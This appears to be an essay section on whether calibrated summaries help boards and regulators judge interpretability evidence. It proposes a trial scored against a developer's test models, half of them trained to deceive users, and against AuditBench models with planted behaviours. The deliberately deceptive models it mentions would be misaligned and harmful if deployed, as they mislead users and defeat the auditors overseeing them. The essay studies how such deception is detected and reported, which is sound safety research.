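Medical researchers have tested summary-of-findings tables on the kind of people who use them. Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010) randomly assigned participants to receive a systematic review with or without such a table. In a trial with 33 people at a meeting of Cochrane, the organisation that publishes the reviews, 93% of those with the table answered one question about the results correctly, compared with 44% of those without it. On a second question, the figures were 87% and 11%. People with the table took an average of 90 seconds to find the key information, compared with four minutes for the others.

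These effects are very large, but the trial was small. It tested whether people could find and understand a result, which is easier than deciding how much weight the result deserves.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with a task closer to what a board does. The 235 participants included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each read either a short card or a full report about a proposed AI system, then wrote an email supporting or opposing it. All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. But this doesn't show that more of their decisions were right, because someone can write an excellent email in support of the wrong decision.

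Wording matters within a summary too. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand a risk better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". This is a reason to prefer the developer's statement that its search "missed 8 of 20 models" to a detection rate of 60%.

### Can disclosure itself raise unearned trust?

Bogucka and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a longer one, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Length alone may therefore reassure people. The result from Karny and colleagues, if it is real, is similar, because people trusted a chatbot more after seeing a chart that didn't make them feel any better at predicting the chatbot's behavior.

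What a developer discloses probably matters more than how much. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, disclosing uncertainty never raised trust and sometimes lowered it a little. It is riskier to describe a model's workings at length without saying how often the method is wrong. A ten-page account of the 40 attention heads that left out the error rate would carry this risk, even if every sentence in it were true.

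Self-reported trust may also exaggerate the problem. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people reported more confidence in a model with a short, visible formula than in a more complex model whose workings were hidden, but they followed its predictions no more closely.

### How far do these results apply to boards and regulators?

Most participants were students or members of the public who spent a few minutes alone reading a text that had no consequences for them. Directors have more time, can question the team, and can discuss the answer with each other. But a director with long experience in finance knows no more about activations than a student does, so the experts who were not swayed by irrelevant neuroscience are a poor guide to how a board will react.

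Experts are a better guide to how auditors judge findings, but even experts make mistakes. In the study by Väth and colleagues, people with more expertise were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some senior researchers gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the finding.

Directors also have a stake in what the evidence shows, unlike most study participants. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. People judged the same study sound when its result fitted their beliefs and poor when it didn't. A board that hopes to release a model may therefore too readily accept a probe's failure to detect a problem, while a regulator who distrusts the company may dismiss the same result even when it is sound. Better formatting won't necessarily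 fix this, although adding numbers to the IPCC's probability terms did help people of all opinions.

### The missing trial

To find out whether calibrated reports improve readers' judgements, researchers would have to show different readers different reports about the same models, and score their judgements against the correct answers. The developer's 40 test models would be suitable because the developer knows which 20 it trained to deceive. Researchers would tell readers that half the models are deceptive, randomly assign each reader to one type of report, and ask for the probability that each model deceives users.

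| Report | What the comparison would show |
| --- | --- |
| Behavioural results only | How well readers judge without any internal evidence |
| The same, plus a true but irrelevant paragraph about the model's layers | Whether merely mentioning internals persuades people |
| The same, plus the developer's original sentence | How much harm an uncalibrated claim does |
| The same, plus the one-page summary | Whether the recommended practices help as a package |
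| The same, plus a summary with one practice removed, such as the detection rate | Which practices make the difference |

The usual score for such estimates is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a deceptive model as 1 and an honest one as 0. Lower scores are better. The developer's search found nothing worrying in 26 of the 40 models, and eight of those 26 were deceptive. A reader with no other useful evidence should therefore answer 31% for each of them, and would score 0.21 on average. A reader who took "found nothing worrying" at face value and answered 5% would score 0.28. That reader would have done better to ignore the report and answer 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

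With about 175 readers for each type of report, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.3 between two types. Researchers would also need to test reports on many models. In the study by Väth and colleagues, ratings varied about as much between the 18 psychological findings as between good and bad explanations, so a result from two or three models might not apply to others. Few people audit AI companies or sit on their boards, so researchers could refine the reports with laypeople first, then ask a smaller group of professionals to judge several models each. They could also promise some readers a bonus if the model is released, to see whether the summary still helps people who want a particular answer.

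The main expense of a trial would be the models, and some already exist. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in 56 models for *AuditBench*, though a trial would also need comparable models with nothing planted. The trial would not show whether planted deception resembles natural deception. That question is about the evidence in the reports, and researchers can test how well people read the reports without answering it.
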